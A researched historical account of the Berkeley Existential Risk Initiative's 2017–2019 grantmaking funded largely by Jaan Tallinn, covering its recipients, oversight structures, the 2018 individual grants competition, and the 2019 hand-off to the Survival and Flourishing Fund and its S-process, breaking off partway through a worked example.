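# BERI's Grantmaking, 2017–2019, and the Origin of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

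## What BERI was and how it came to distribute Jaan Tallinn's money

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that provides free services to university research groups working to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017. For about two years BERI also ran a grants program, funded largely by the Estonian programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. In August 2019 it announced that it would hand this work to others. About $2 million from the program became the initial funding for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has since organized the evaluation of grant applications for donors.

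Tallinn helped found the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, and invested the proceeds in technology companies, including the London AI company DeepMind. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) reports that the DeepMind investment first made him fear that superhuman AI might destroy the human race. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He therefore had little need for BERI to identify the main organizations in the field.

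### Public charities and donor-advised funds

Under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, charitable organizations pay no tax on most of their income, and donors can deduct what they give. The law divides these organizations into public charities, which usually draw support from many donors, and private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company and face stricter rules, for instance on grants to individuals. BERI's *Transparency* page lists the organization as a public charity.

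A wealthy donor who doesn't want to run a foundation or choose every recipient at once can open a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a public charity known as the sponsor. The donor makes an irrevocable gift to the sponsor, takes the tax deduction that year, and later recommends which charities the account should pay. The sponsor legally owns the money and can refuse a recommendation, but rarely does. But the donor or an adviser still has to find good recipients, and the tax code penalizes payments from a DAF to individuals.

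### A helper for university researchers

BERI originally planned to support researchers mainly with services rather than grants. In a 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, it offered them "administrative, logistical, technical, and occasionally financial support". BERI pitched itself as faster than a university because a small nonprofit could hire a contractor for a short project, typically try the person out for two months, and then extend or end the work with far less bureaucracy.

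BERI had two small successes, both with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. When CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, university staff could not help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer, who often made changes the same day they were requested. Next, BERI wanted to hire a machine learning engineer to reproduce published results, a typesetter for papers and an illustrator. With more money, it might also provide office snacks and ergonomic desks. It listed grants only among these extras, as a way to sponsor visiting researchers or pay for workshops and courses.

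BERI was tiny when it made the proposal. Critch directed it as a volunteer and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it, because he had a full-time research job. The only other people working for it were a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant, and a few contractors. BERI had about $50,000 available: roughly $30,000 in hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges, and a $5,000 loan due before the end of the year.

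### The donations of 2017

Some of BERI's earliest money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pool of donations from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their time and money. Critch had asked for $50,000. In March 2017 the fund paid $14,838.02, all it held, and the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund supplied the rest. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) payout report, the fund's manager found the idea sensible, knew Critch, believed he could carry it out, and expected to be able to judge the results in a year or two. The manager "did not check much" whether anyone else would have funded it.

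Open Philanthropy followed in July with $403,890, the sum of two lines in BERI's budget for the next year and a half: $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. The grant did not include a further $245,810 that BERI had requested for expansion. Open Philanthropy explained on its grant page, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, that universities often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support, and that it valued BERI for filling that gap. The page does not mention BERI making grants to other organizations.

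Yet BERI announced a grants program that September, with two grants of $100,000 each. In December Tallinn gave the program about $5 million, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled mainly from BERI's blog and reports. The gift was about twelve times the size of Open Philanthropy's grant and about a hundred times what BERI had available when it wrote its proposal. BERI also received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000 each that month, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation.

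Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a page that reproduces figures from the charity's tax returns, lists BERI's 2017 revenue as $8,278,780. The donations described here, including the full $50,000 from the spring, total about $5.65 million, which leaves about $2.6 million unexplained. Part of that presumably paid for the grants BERI announced in September, since Open Philanthropy had given its money for other purposes and Tallinn's $5 million had not yet arrived.

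Tallinn may also have supplied some of the missing sum. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* puts his total giving to BERI at more than $7 million by July 2022, but it does not date the individual gifts, so the extra $2 million could have come later. BERI's donor list is of limited help because it names only donors who have given explicit permission and adds the others together in one line per year. Where money came through a donor-advised fund, the list may show the adviser's name instead of the legal donor's.

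The yearly totals show how much the organization came to depend on money from 2017. The BERI Support Fund, the second charity in the table, was a separate corporation that Critch also led.

| Charity and year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI, 2017 | $8,278,780 | $668,662 | $7,610,118 |
| BERI, 2018 | $1,668,068 | $3,839,522 | $5,438,664 |
| BERI, 2019 | $860,570 | $3,505,219 | $2,857,038 |
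| BERI Support Fund, 2018 | $1,513,678 | $3,984 | $1,509,694 |
| BERI Support Fund, 2019 | $340,849 | $1,100,867 | $749,676 |

Over 2018 and 2019, BERI spent about $7.3 million on grants, staff and services, and took in about $2.5 million. Most of the difference came from money it had received in its first year.

### What Tallinn could gain by giving through BERI

Timelines Wiki records the size and destination of the December gift but not the reason for it, so Tallinn's motives have to be inferred. The most likely reason is that BERI could do the work of grantmaking, which includes finding candidates, reading their budgets, checking their legal status, drawing up agreements and following up afterwards. The holder of a DAF does most of this alone or pays an adviser. BERI had staff for the paperwork, and its director, Critch, worked in the field and knew many of the people in it. BERI's 2019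 notice, quoted in the forum post *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, called Critch "instrumental" in making the grants that Tallinn's donations paid for. This is consistent with Tallinn relying on Critch's judgment as much as on BERI's administration.

BERI could also pay individuals, which a DAF could not. It ran a competition for them in 2018, and according to the same notice, Tallinn had sponsored individual grants too. In its tax return for 2017, BERI described its main strategy as taking on "ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator," for projects that its research collaborators considered important.

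Tax probably mattered less to the choice. When explaining a gift to Faculty, a London AI company, Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency and that converting it to cash before giving it away would have meant needless capital gains tax. A US public charity can generally accept cryptocurrency and sell it without paying tax on the gain, so more of the value reaches the cause. But many DAF sponsors can do the same, so the tax saving does little to explain why he would give it to BERI. It is also unclear whether the $5 million came in cryptocurrency.

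In exchange for these benefits, Tallinn gave up control of the money. A donor to a public charity can state a purpose for the gift and offer advice, but the charity must make the final decision. BERI had $5 million in its account, so it mattered a good deal who inside BERI made that decision.

### Who oversaw the grants

At first, Critch made most of the decisions. Under the 2017 proposal, he vetted every task BERI took on, asking how much good it would do and whether someone else would do it anyway, and he consulted advisers. This was a reasonable way to decide whether to lend out a web developer, but giving away millions called for a more thorough process.

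Critch seems to have been thinking about this before Tallinn's large gift arrived. On October 19, 2017, he published a post on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and oversight. According to Timelines Wiki, its ethics section referred to two essays from his personal blog on what he called "deserving trust". The first used Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which a very good predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a smaller prize behind. In the second, subtitled "It's not about reputation", Critch wrote that he wanted to know, for himself, that he and his colleagues were "deserving of the implicit trust" of the societies and institutions that had empowered them.

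By 2018 BERI had a more formal procedure, at least for grants to individuals. When it announced that year's competition, it promised an anonymous selection committee of three or more people, at least 21% of them from outside BERI. It also promised to assign each project a grant investigator to make sure the recipient met the terms.

The selection committee's recommendations went to BERI's "First Grant Fund Committee" and to the board of directors for approval, according to Grantable's *Project Grants Program*, a listing in a commercial directory of funding opportunities. The listing does not include the names of the Grant Fund Committee's members or the number of recommendations that either body rejected, so it is hard to tell whether this approval was a real check or a formality. The listing also covers only the competition for individuals, and BERI may have approved the larger grants to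 organizations differently.

### The BERI Support Fund

In January 2018, a month after Tallinn's gift, Critch and his colleagues incorporated the BERI Support Fund. Rice wrote in a Timelines Wiki entry that the fund created more oversight of grantmaking, then added "how?" in brackets.

According to the fund's 2018 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, the fund was a Type I supporting organization, a charity that exists to support another charity and operates under its supervision or control. BERI could appoint a majority of the fund's directors, which gave it authority over the fund on paper. The fund's statement of purpose limited it to supporting charities that its donors did not control, directly or indirectly, so it could support BERI only as long as none of its donors controlled BERI.

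It provided much less of a check on BERI itself. The fund had three directors. Critch, the president, spent half an hour a week on the fund and 7.7 hours a week on BERI. The treasurer, McKenzie Ashkie, received $13,079 from BERI that year. Only the secretary, Raymond Arnold, reported no hours of work for BERI. The fund had no employees, and BERI did most of its administration.

There may have been a second reason to set up the fund, though this too is inference. A charity like BERI normally has to show that a good share of its support comes from the general public, and very large gifts from one person make that harder. A supporting organization does not have to pass this test, because its status rests on its tie to the charity it supports. A fund of this kind could accept a large gift without making the test harder for BERI to pass.

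Nearly all of the fund's money in 2018 came from a single gift of "in-kind property" worth $1,532,801. The fund sold property for $1,513,378, at a loss of $19,423. The public copy of its tax return withholds the donor's name and doesn't describe the property further. It therefore doesn't establish that the gift was cryptocurrency or that it came from Tallinn, though what he told Kahn about his wealth suggests both possibilities. The fund also reported receiving a gift or grant from a related organization and listed BERI as its related organization, so the property may have passed through BERI first.

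The fund made no grants in its first year. Its officers reported that they had begun some grant investigations and finished none. They may have been waiting for the tax authorities, since 501c3lookup's *BERI Support Fund* dates the ruling on the fund's charitable status to September 2018. (The same entry classifies the fund as a community health clinic, so it is not a source to lean on heavily.)

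The fund then spent $1.10 million in 2019. Nearly all of this was presumably grants, since its running costs the year before had been under $4,000. The yearly totals do not identify the recipients. The fund had $749,676 left at the end of 2019 and $16,680 at the start of 2021. According to its final return, also on Siviq, it gave that last sum to BERI on December 28, 2021, and then dissolved.

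## Whom BERI funded and how it chose them

BERI gave most of its early grant money to organizations with close ties to Critch or Tallinn. From September 2017 to March 2018, it made nine grants to four organizations, totaling $1,375,000. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, received $1 million of this.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on making advanced AI safe, received $200,000. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on the dangers of powerful technologies, received $150,000. The remaining $25,000 went to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, for two conferences. The dates and amounts below come from Timelines Wiki.

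| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Launch of the grants program |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | Launch of the grants program |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | Not stated |
| November 2017 | AAAI | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | MIRI's year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | CFAR | $100,000 | Not stated |
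| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, a rebuilt version of an online forum about reasoning and AI |
| February or March 2018 | AAAI | $5,000 | Spring symposium on AI and society |

BERI's grantmaking sped up in December 2017, the month of Tallinn's $5 million gift. BERI had approved $270,000 by the end of November. Over the next four months it gave $1,105,000, equal to about 22% of the gift.

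The grant toward CFAR's venue made up 58% of the total. BERI classified it as general support, which normally leaves a recipient free to spend the money as it likes. So although both sides expected CFAR to buy a building, BERI may have had little power to require it.

### How BERI picked organizations

Critch probably had a large say in which organizations received money, judging by the 2019 notice quoted in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. He co-founded CFAR and worked as a research fellow at MIRI, according to his biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website. These two organizations received 87% of the money in the table. Tallinn had co-founded FLI, which received another 11%. Only the AAAI grants, less than 2% of the total, went to an organization with no obvious tie to either man.

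The grants may have been good despite these ties. Critch had seen CFAR and MIRI from the inside and could probably judge their staff and plans better than an outsider could. Tallinn had also given money to MIRI himself, so he might well have chosen some of the same recipients without BERI. But a person may overrate an organization he founded, and a grantmaker who relies on people he knows may never hear of a better candidate. BERI's bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy, according to its *Transparency* page, but it is unclear whether Critch stepped aside when BERI considered funding CFAR.

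In April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Anna Salamon of CFAR managed it and joined BERI as a volunteer. According to Timelines Wiki, the announcement included no specific plans for activities.

BERI relied on insiders as a matter of policy. In the mission statement on its 2017 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, it left it to research collaborators who had made existential risk reduction both their "primary career ambition" and their "primary area of intellectual focus" to judge which technologies posed the gravest dangers. This meant that people who had thought hard about the subject made the decision, but it gave little say to anyone who doubted the field's priorities, since doubters were unlikely to have built careers on them.

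BERI made some effort to find candidates outside its circle by asking readers of its *Semi-annual report* (2018) for information about small existential risk initiatives it might fund. The report may instead date from August 2017, because Timelines Wiki cites a semi-annual report from that month. If so, the request had little visible effect on the grants in the table, which all went to established organizations.

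On December 9, 2018, Critch also asked the public about particular candidates in a post titled "Seeking information on three potential grantee organizations", which the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on BERI lists as a related post. The post may have been part of the grant investigations that the BERI Support Fund reported starting that year. A public request lets people who don't know the grantmaker report problems, but in such a small field, some may hesitate to criticize an organization they could later work for or with.

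### Organizational grants after March 2018

BERI spent far more after March 2018 than before, but its later recipients are harder to trace. The timeline ends in April 2018, and BERI's *Transparency* page links to annual reports only from 2020 onward. It also links to financial statements for 2017 and for 2019 through 2023, but not for 2018, when BERI spent more than in 2017 or 2019.

BERI's total spending gives a rough idea of how much is missing. BERI spent $3.84 million in 2018. The grants in the table account for $905,000 of that, and the competition for individuals described below accounts for at most another $799,465. That leaves at least $2.1 million for staff, services and any other grants. In 2019, BERI spent $3.5 million. Roughly $2 million of that went to SFF, which leaves about $1.5 million for everything else.

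Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a profile compiled from the charity's tax filings, provides a second way to estimate the gap. It lists 18 grants worth $5,923,837 from 2018 through 2022, apparently all to organizations. The two grants from 2022 total $91,121. Subtracting those two grants, CFAR's $900,000 from early 2018, and the money for SFF leaves about $2.9 million for grants to organizations between April 2018 and the end of 2021. If the total also includes the 2017 grants, the figure falls to about $2.5 million. Neither estimate covers the BERI Support Fund, which filed its own returns.

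BERI's public tax returns should show who received this money, because a US charity must normally name each domestic organization to which it gave more than $5,000 in the year. Intellispect names the recipients only for 2022. That year, CFAR received $70,125 for Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong. This was probably the money left over from the Bay Area initiative, since BERI reported that year that it had passed those funds to another organization for a similar program.

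### Grants to individuals

On December 1, 2017, BERI announced an experimental program called Computing Grants, its first beyond grants to organizations. The name suggests that the program paid for computing power for machine learning research. Timelines Wiki lists no awards from it, and it seems to have been small.

Project Grants were a larger undertaking. BERI had started out by hiring contractors to help researchers, and in June 2018 it invited individuals to apply for funding to run their own projects. The round was for people who would need less oversight than a typical contractor, including those who might cut their hours at an existing job or use their free time to work on existential risk. BERI set a budget of $750,000 and called the round the start of a larger program of grants to individuals.

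People from any country could apply if they had a working knowledge of English. They had about three weeks to fill out an online form, and could ask one or two people to send recommendations. The announcement made the recommendations optional, but Grantable describes references as a requirement. The discrepancy may come from BERI's reference forms, which BERI later acknowledged had been unclear.

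A committee would then rank the projects and fund them from the top down until the budget ran out, though BERI reserved the right to change the budget if the applications were better or worse than expected. Each committee member needed at least a year of experience in leadership, management or research at an institution devoted to humanity's long-term survival. The members were anonymous, which protected them from lobbying and resentful applicants but also prevented outsiders from checking whether they had personal ties to grant winners.

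BERI promised that at least 21% of the committee would come from outside BERI. A committee of three or four could meet this rule with one outsider, but a committee of five would have needed two, because one in five is only 20%. According to Grantable, the committee had three members, so one outsider would have been enough, and the other two members could have outvoted that person.

BERI planned to notify the winners by August 31, once its board had approved the committee's choices. Winners who wanted to reduce their working hours then had to negotiate this with their employer, and BERI asked for the agreement in writing. If a winner could not reach an agreement within four weeks, BERI might offer a place to someone on the shortlist.

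Some winners also had to settle who would own the results of their work. When a winner's employer was a university or public charity, BERI gave up all intellectual property rights to the work, partly to simplify negotiations. It would not do this for other employers, but an applicant who worked for a company could submit an offer from the company on terms favorable to BERI, and the committee would take the offer into account.

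### How much a person could receive

BERI tied the maximum grant to the share of a full working week that a person would spend on the project. For a time share *t*, the yearly limits were:

- total grant: at most $300,000 × *t*
- salary: at most $150,000 × *t*

Someone who gave 40% of their time could therefore receive up to $120,000 a year, of which no more than $60,000 could be salary. The rest had to pay for project expenses. Someone working full-time could receive up to $300,000, with at most $150,000 as salary. The maximum rate of pay was the same for everyone, regardless of how much time they gave.

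Another rule limited each person to 50 hours of work a week for BERI and all other employers combined. BERI counted one eight-hour day a week as 20% of a person's time. Someone who kept a 40-hour job could spend at most ten hours a week, or 25% of their time, on the project. They could receive up to $75,000 a year for it, including $37,500 in salary.

Grantees could also ask BERI to hold part of the money and spend it on their behalf, for instance to pay contractors or reimburse expenses. They would not receive that part as income, which could lower their tax bill.

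### When a project failed

BERI expected grantees to finish their projects or write a report explaining what had gone wrong and what they had learned. It could ask for the money back if it decided both that the grantee had not made a strong effort and that the lessons from the failure were not especially valuable. BERI accepted honest attempts that failed, and it told applicants that it valued exploratory work.

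One commenter on the announcement worried that the repayment rule could undermine the program. The commenter suspected that much of a grant's benefit was the financial security to attempt valuable projects that people could not otherwise afford, and that grantees who feared having to repay the money after six or twelve months would lose much of that security. The commenter asked whether regular check-ins, perhaps monthly, could reassure grantees that they were doing enough.

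BERI replied that it was quite unlikely to ever ask for money back. It intended to choose people of integrity and expected several projects to fail, but thought the lessons would probably still justify the cost. Anyone still nervous could have monthly or quarterly check-ins, or agree with BERI in advance on what would count as a strong effort.

BERI offered to make an agreement in advance, which dealt with most of the problem because it could replace BERI's later judgment with a standard the grantee already knew. But the grantee had to ask for the agreement. Without one, someone who had given up a salary and spent the grant on rent would still have depended on BERI's goodwill, and even a small chance of having to repay tens of thousands of dollars could put off a cautious person.

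### The results of the 2018 round

BERI received 55 applications and made 18 grants totaling $799,465, exceeding its budget by $49,465, or about 7%. The grants ranged from $1,900 to $150,000, with a mean of $44,415. These figures come from Grantable, a commercial directory, but their precision suggests that the directory took them from BERI's own account of the round.

About a third of applicants received grants. The largest grant was half of the yearly maximum for a full-time project. It was enough to pay one person full-time for a year at the highest permitted salary, or for six months at that salary with an equal amount for expenses.

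Grantable does not name the winners or give the amount each project received. The subjects it lists include AI safety, AI policy, forecasts of AI progress, and online platforms for predicting existential risks. It also lists offering existential risk researchers "circling", a group practice in which people describe how they experience one another in the moment. The program also covered conference travel, training and computing resources, any of which might explain an award as small as $1,900.

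The committee considered applicants' abilities and past achievements, how closely their earlier work resembled the proposed project, what their references said, and how competent those references were. It weighed the project's likely and potential impact, cost-effectiveness and possible harm. It also asked what would happen without BERI's money, much as Critch had when he vetted BERI's early tasks.

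One criterion was a record of commitment to "long-term futurist causes". This made sense because BERI promised light oversight, and someone who had worked on existential risk for years was less likely to take the money and lose interest. But it put newcomers at a disadvantage, including people who would have used a grant to start working on the subject.

The review took about 77 person-hours, an average of 84 minutes per application. In that time the committee read the proposals, contacted references, consulted advisers and asked some applicants for more information. This was little time for a decision on $150,000, although the committee presumably spent longer on the strongest applications. BERI planned to improve the process for later rounds and considered changing the criteria.

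BERI gave away $535 less in the whole competition than it had granted CFAR in one month. It continued to support individuals for several more years and finished administering the last of these grants in 2022. Intellispect lists $126,500 in grants to individuals in the United States for that year.

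## The hand-off to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019

On August 27, 2019, Milan Griffes posted a notice from BERI on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. BERI planned to stop using Tallinn's donations to make grants to charities and to hand that work to "one or more other teams and/or processes" outside BERI, which it did not name. Critch would oversee the transfer and would probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI gave no reason for the change in the notice, and SFF gives none in its account of its founding.

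The change did not apply to grants for individuals. BERI would still administer those connected to its university collaborations. It had not decided whether or when to ask Tallinn to pay for another open competition like the one in 2018.

Thirteen days later, Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, introduced SFF on the same forum in *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*. SFF planned to give away $1 million to $2 million, and applicants had less than four weeks to apply. Habryka, who was helping to distribute the money, wrote that SFF was taking over "a significant chunk" of BERI's grantmaking, but added "as I understand it".

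### What SFF was at the start

SFF's website describes it as a "virtual fund" that collects and evaluates applications to help donors decide where to give. It started with the roughly $2 million from BERI's organizational grants program. SFF is not a charity itself, but it has a donor-advised fund in its own name at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity in California.

This arrangement spared SFF much of the work of running a charity, because the foundation could check recipients' legal status and send the payments. It also made SFF's grants harder for outsiders to track. A DAF does not file its own tax return, and a sponsor's return does not show which account paid for which grant. The public therefore depends on SFF's website for a list of its grants.

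BERI had promised to hand the work to a separate team or process. Legally, it did, since it no longer owned the $2 million. But at the end of 2019, SFF's advisers were BERI's board members, so largely the same people could still decide where the money went.

SFF made its first six grants, worth $880,000, in the third quarter of 2019, which ended about five weeks after Griffes shared the notice. It did not ask for written applications until the next round. The largest grant, $280,000, went to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. LessWrong received $260,000, FLI $130,000 and CFAR $110,000. These three organizations, all of which BERI had funded before, received 57% of the money. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $60,000, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn had co-founded, received $40,000.

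SFF also took its purpose from BERI, whose stated mission was to improve "human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". SFF changed "human civilization's" to "humanity's" and named itself after the last three words.

Critch remained central to the effort but had less formal power over individual grants than he had as BERI's director. He set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-process, SFF's method of combining several people's judgments. In the last quarter of 2019, he was one of six evaluators, according to SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). His research also benefited from the new arrangement. In the first half of 2021, SFF listed an $898,000 grant from Tallinn for his work at CHAI.

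Tallinn had given up control of his gifts to BERI, but in SFF's last round of 2019 he took part as a donor himself, alongside SFF's account, and helped decide the final amounts. His new donations no longer had to pass through BERI.

### The limit to charities

At first SFF gave grants only to charities. Someone with a project had to belong to an existing charity, found one, or persuade one to sponsor the project by receiving the grant and taking legal responsibility for how it was spent. SFF set this limit largely because paying individuals, as BERI had done, was legally and practically more complicated.

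University researchers were in a better position because their employers could accept charitable grants. In the first half of 2020, for example, SFF listed a $30,000 grant from Tallinn to Johns Hopkins University so that Griffes could study for a master's degree in mental health.

People outside universities needed a charity willing to sponsor them, and for a small project the search might not have been worth the trouble. BERI's smallest Project Grant was $1,900, and it seems very unlikely that a charity would have drawn up a sponsorship agreement for that amount, or that an applicant would have spent weeks looking for a sponsor.

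SFF later found another way to pay individuals. Its Initiative Committee makes grants through a separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp. In 2024 the committee recommended an "unconditional gift" of $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and $16,000 to supplement a scholarship for Haydn Belfield, who was working on international governance of dangerous technologies.

### BERI after the hand-off

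BERI returned to its original work with university groups. Sawyer Bernath, who had managed production at an optics manufacturer and a robotics company, became its executive director. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry dates Bernath's tenure from 2020, while *Sawyer Bernath*, a profile on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives 2019 to 2024. Both could be right if Bernath took over late in 2019. Critch is still BERI's volunteer president.

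Other funders continued to support this work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, lists a grant of $705,000 over two years for BERI's work with CHAI, including a year of support for machine learning researchers BERI had hired. Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 in general support for BERI.

BERI soon received SFF grants itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains that six evaluators recommended grants in the second half of 2020 to Tallinn, SFF itself, and Jed McCaleb, a programmer and cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Tallinn gave BERI $247,000 in that round. SFF's website lists this as general support, which BERI could have spent on anything within its mission. But on December 20, 2020, CHAI announced in *CHAI and BERI Receive Donations* that the money was for BERI's work with CHAI. BERI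 may have chosen to spend an unrestricted grant that way, or SFF may have used "general support" loosely.

BERI also became a receiving charity, a legal entity that accepts grants on behalf of other projects. It appears in both roles in SFF's 2026 main round. The money came from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and one of Open Philanthropy's main donors. The matching pledges pay out only if the project raises money elsewhere.

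| Purpose of the grant to BERI | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERI's general support | $221,000 | $328,000 | none |
| BERI's collaboration with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley | $57,000 | none | none |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $149,000 | $1,246,000 | $206,000 |
| GreenEarth | $197,000 | $181,000 | $82,000 |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, University of Chicago | $19,000 | $310,000 | none |
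| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | $186,000 | none | $39,000 |
| ILINA Program | $121,000 | none | $459,000 |

Excluding the matching pledges, these grants total $3,015,000. BERI received $606,000 for its own operations and its collaboration at Berkeley, and $2,409,000 for projects listed under other names. Moskovitz provided about two-thirds of the total, so most of the money BERI received through SFF no longer came from Tallinn.

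SFF's website lists about $8.6 million in grants from 2020 through 2026 with BERI as the receiving charity, again excluding matching pledges. Only $982,000 of that (11%), including the $247,000 from 2020, was general support for BERI itself. The rest was for named collaborations and projects. One of them, the Oxford China Policy Lab, received $252,000 in 2023 from FLI, which BERI had first funded in 2017.

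Because BERI mostly spends money on its collaborators' behalf, it makes few grants of its own, and those grants are a small part of its role in the field. In 2023 it made two, totaling $66,000, according to Grantable. In that year's SFF rounds, it was the receiving charity for nearly $2 million.

### What the two websites document

The hand-off happened in 2019, one of the years for which BERI has no annual report. According to BERI's *Transparency* page, an accountant reviewed the 2019 financial statements but did not audit them. In a review, which is more limited than an audit, the accountant mainly questions management and compares figures, and does little testing of the underlying records. BERI's website still lists the grants program and the BERI Support Fund, both marked as discontinued.

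Copies on other websites fill some of the gaps. Griffes's post preserves the text of the August 2019 notice and links to an archived copy, and BERI itself cross-posted the Project Grants announcement to the EA Forum. Timelines Wiki is a useful guide to the Support Fund's page and BERI's monthly updates up to April 2018. The August 2019 notice dates the individual competition to fall 2018, although BERI had opened applications in June. BERI may have been counting from when it made the awards.

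SFF's website is much better for grants made after the hand-off. It gives each grant's round, source of money, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. But the grants listed are recommendations, and SFF warned in 2019 that some might not happen if they proved too difficult to arrange. The table on its home page also leaves out $1.09 million in grants from Tallinn in the last quarter of 2019, which appear only in that round's announcement.

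SFF's grants from its own account also exceed the money it has explained. The table lists $1.8 million from the account in 2019 and $1.08 million in 2020, together about $880,000 more than BERI's founding grant. If SFF made all these grants, someone must have added money. It may have come from Tallinn or from the BERI Support Fund, which spent about $1.8 million over those two years.

Outside figures do not always match SFF's either. CHAI reported receiving $799,000 from SFF in 2020, while SFF lists $779,000. One of the two figures is probably a typo.

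The gap is larger for grants to BERI. Grantable, drawing on tax filings, counts $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 through 2024, including $12.9 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. SFF lists only about $4.6 million for BERI in its rounds for those years, from all donors. At least $8.3 million of the foundation's grants to BERI are therefore missing from SFF's list. The foundation manages accounts for many donors, so this money may have been unrelated to SFF, or it may have come from Tallinn by another route.

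The EA Forum entry's totals are also difficult to interpret. It lists $7 million or more from Tallinn and more than $1.6 million from SFF. A user named sawyer, presumably Bernath, added the Tallinn figure on July 20, 2022, so it probably came from someone with access to BERI's accounts. But the grants to BERI that SFF's website attributes to Tallinn up to that date add up to $1,616,000, almost exactly the entry's total for SFF. The entry apparently counts Tallinn's grants as SFF money when SFF recommended them. If the $7 million also includes those grants, Tallinn may have given BERI as little as $5.4 million directly, not much more than the $5 million gift of December 2017.

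## How the S-process allocated SFF's first grants

For its 2018 grants to individuals, BERI's committee ranked the applicants in a single list. SFF's method leaves more room for disagreement. Each evaluator, called a Recommender, decides separately how to spend a share of the money, and the donors, called Funders, decide the size of each share. SFF named this the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", because a spreadsheet simulates what would happen if the Funders trusted different Recommenders with different amounts.

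Habryka developed the S-process with Critch and others. He described that work in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of an incubator for software projects. SFF first documented the process for its round in the last quarter of 2019, the earliest in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

SFF may have used the S-process slightly earlier. Its home page lists the six grants from the third quarter of 2019 among grants recommended "using the S-Process and the Initiative Committee". The committee only began in 2024, so those six grants would have come from the S-process. But SFF wrote the list's heading years later, to cover hundreds of grants, and it published no announcement naming the Recommenders or the method for that quarter. BERI's surviving records contain no sign that BERI used the S-process itself.

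### From applications to grants

The process has six steps:

1. Charities apply for money.
2. Each Recommender draws a marginal value function for an application: a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has.
3. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Each Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much the Funder values letting each one direct another dollar.
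5. The software passes each Funder's money to the Recommenders whom that Funder values most at the margin, and they pass it to the applications they value most.
6. The Funders look at the result, make any changes they want, and decide what to give.

In its 2019 announcement, SFF described the curves, the simulation and the Funders' final adjustments. It also mentioned "initial and final versions" of the Recommenders' inputs, so Recommenders could evidently revise them. A year later, SFF said explicitly that Recommenders adjusted their curves through discussion.

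The details of the fifth step come from people who took part later. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes participants taking turns funding whichever remaining opportunity they value most. In 2021, they gave $1,000 per turn. Recommenders set a curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.

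The 2019 spreadsheet may have been cruder. Every grant in that round was a multiple of $10,000, so either the software allocated money in larger steps or the Funders rounded the results. Mowshowitz wrote that the core process had stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications, but this doesn't establish how it worked in 2019.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real round. Suppose a Recommender has $60,000 to direct and two applicants, X and Y. The next dollar to X is worth 10 at first, and its value falls in a straight line to 0 at $100,000. The next dollar to Y is worth 5 at first and also falls to 0 at $100,000. If X has received *x* dollars and Y has received *y*, the values of the next dollar are:

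- for X: 10 × (1 − *x*/100,000)
- for Y: 5 × (1 − *y*/100,000)

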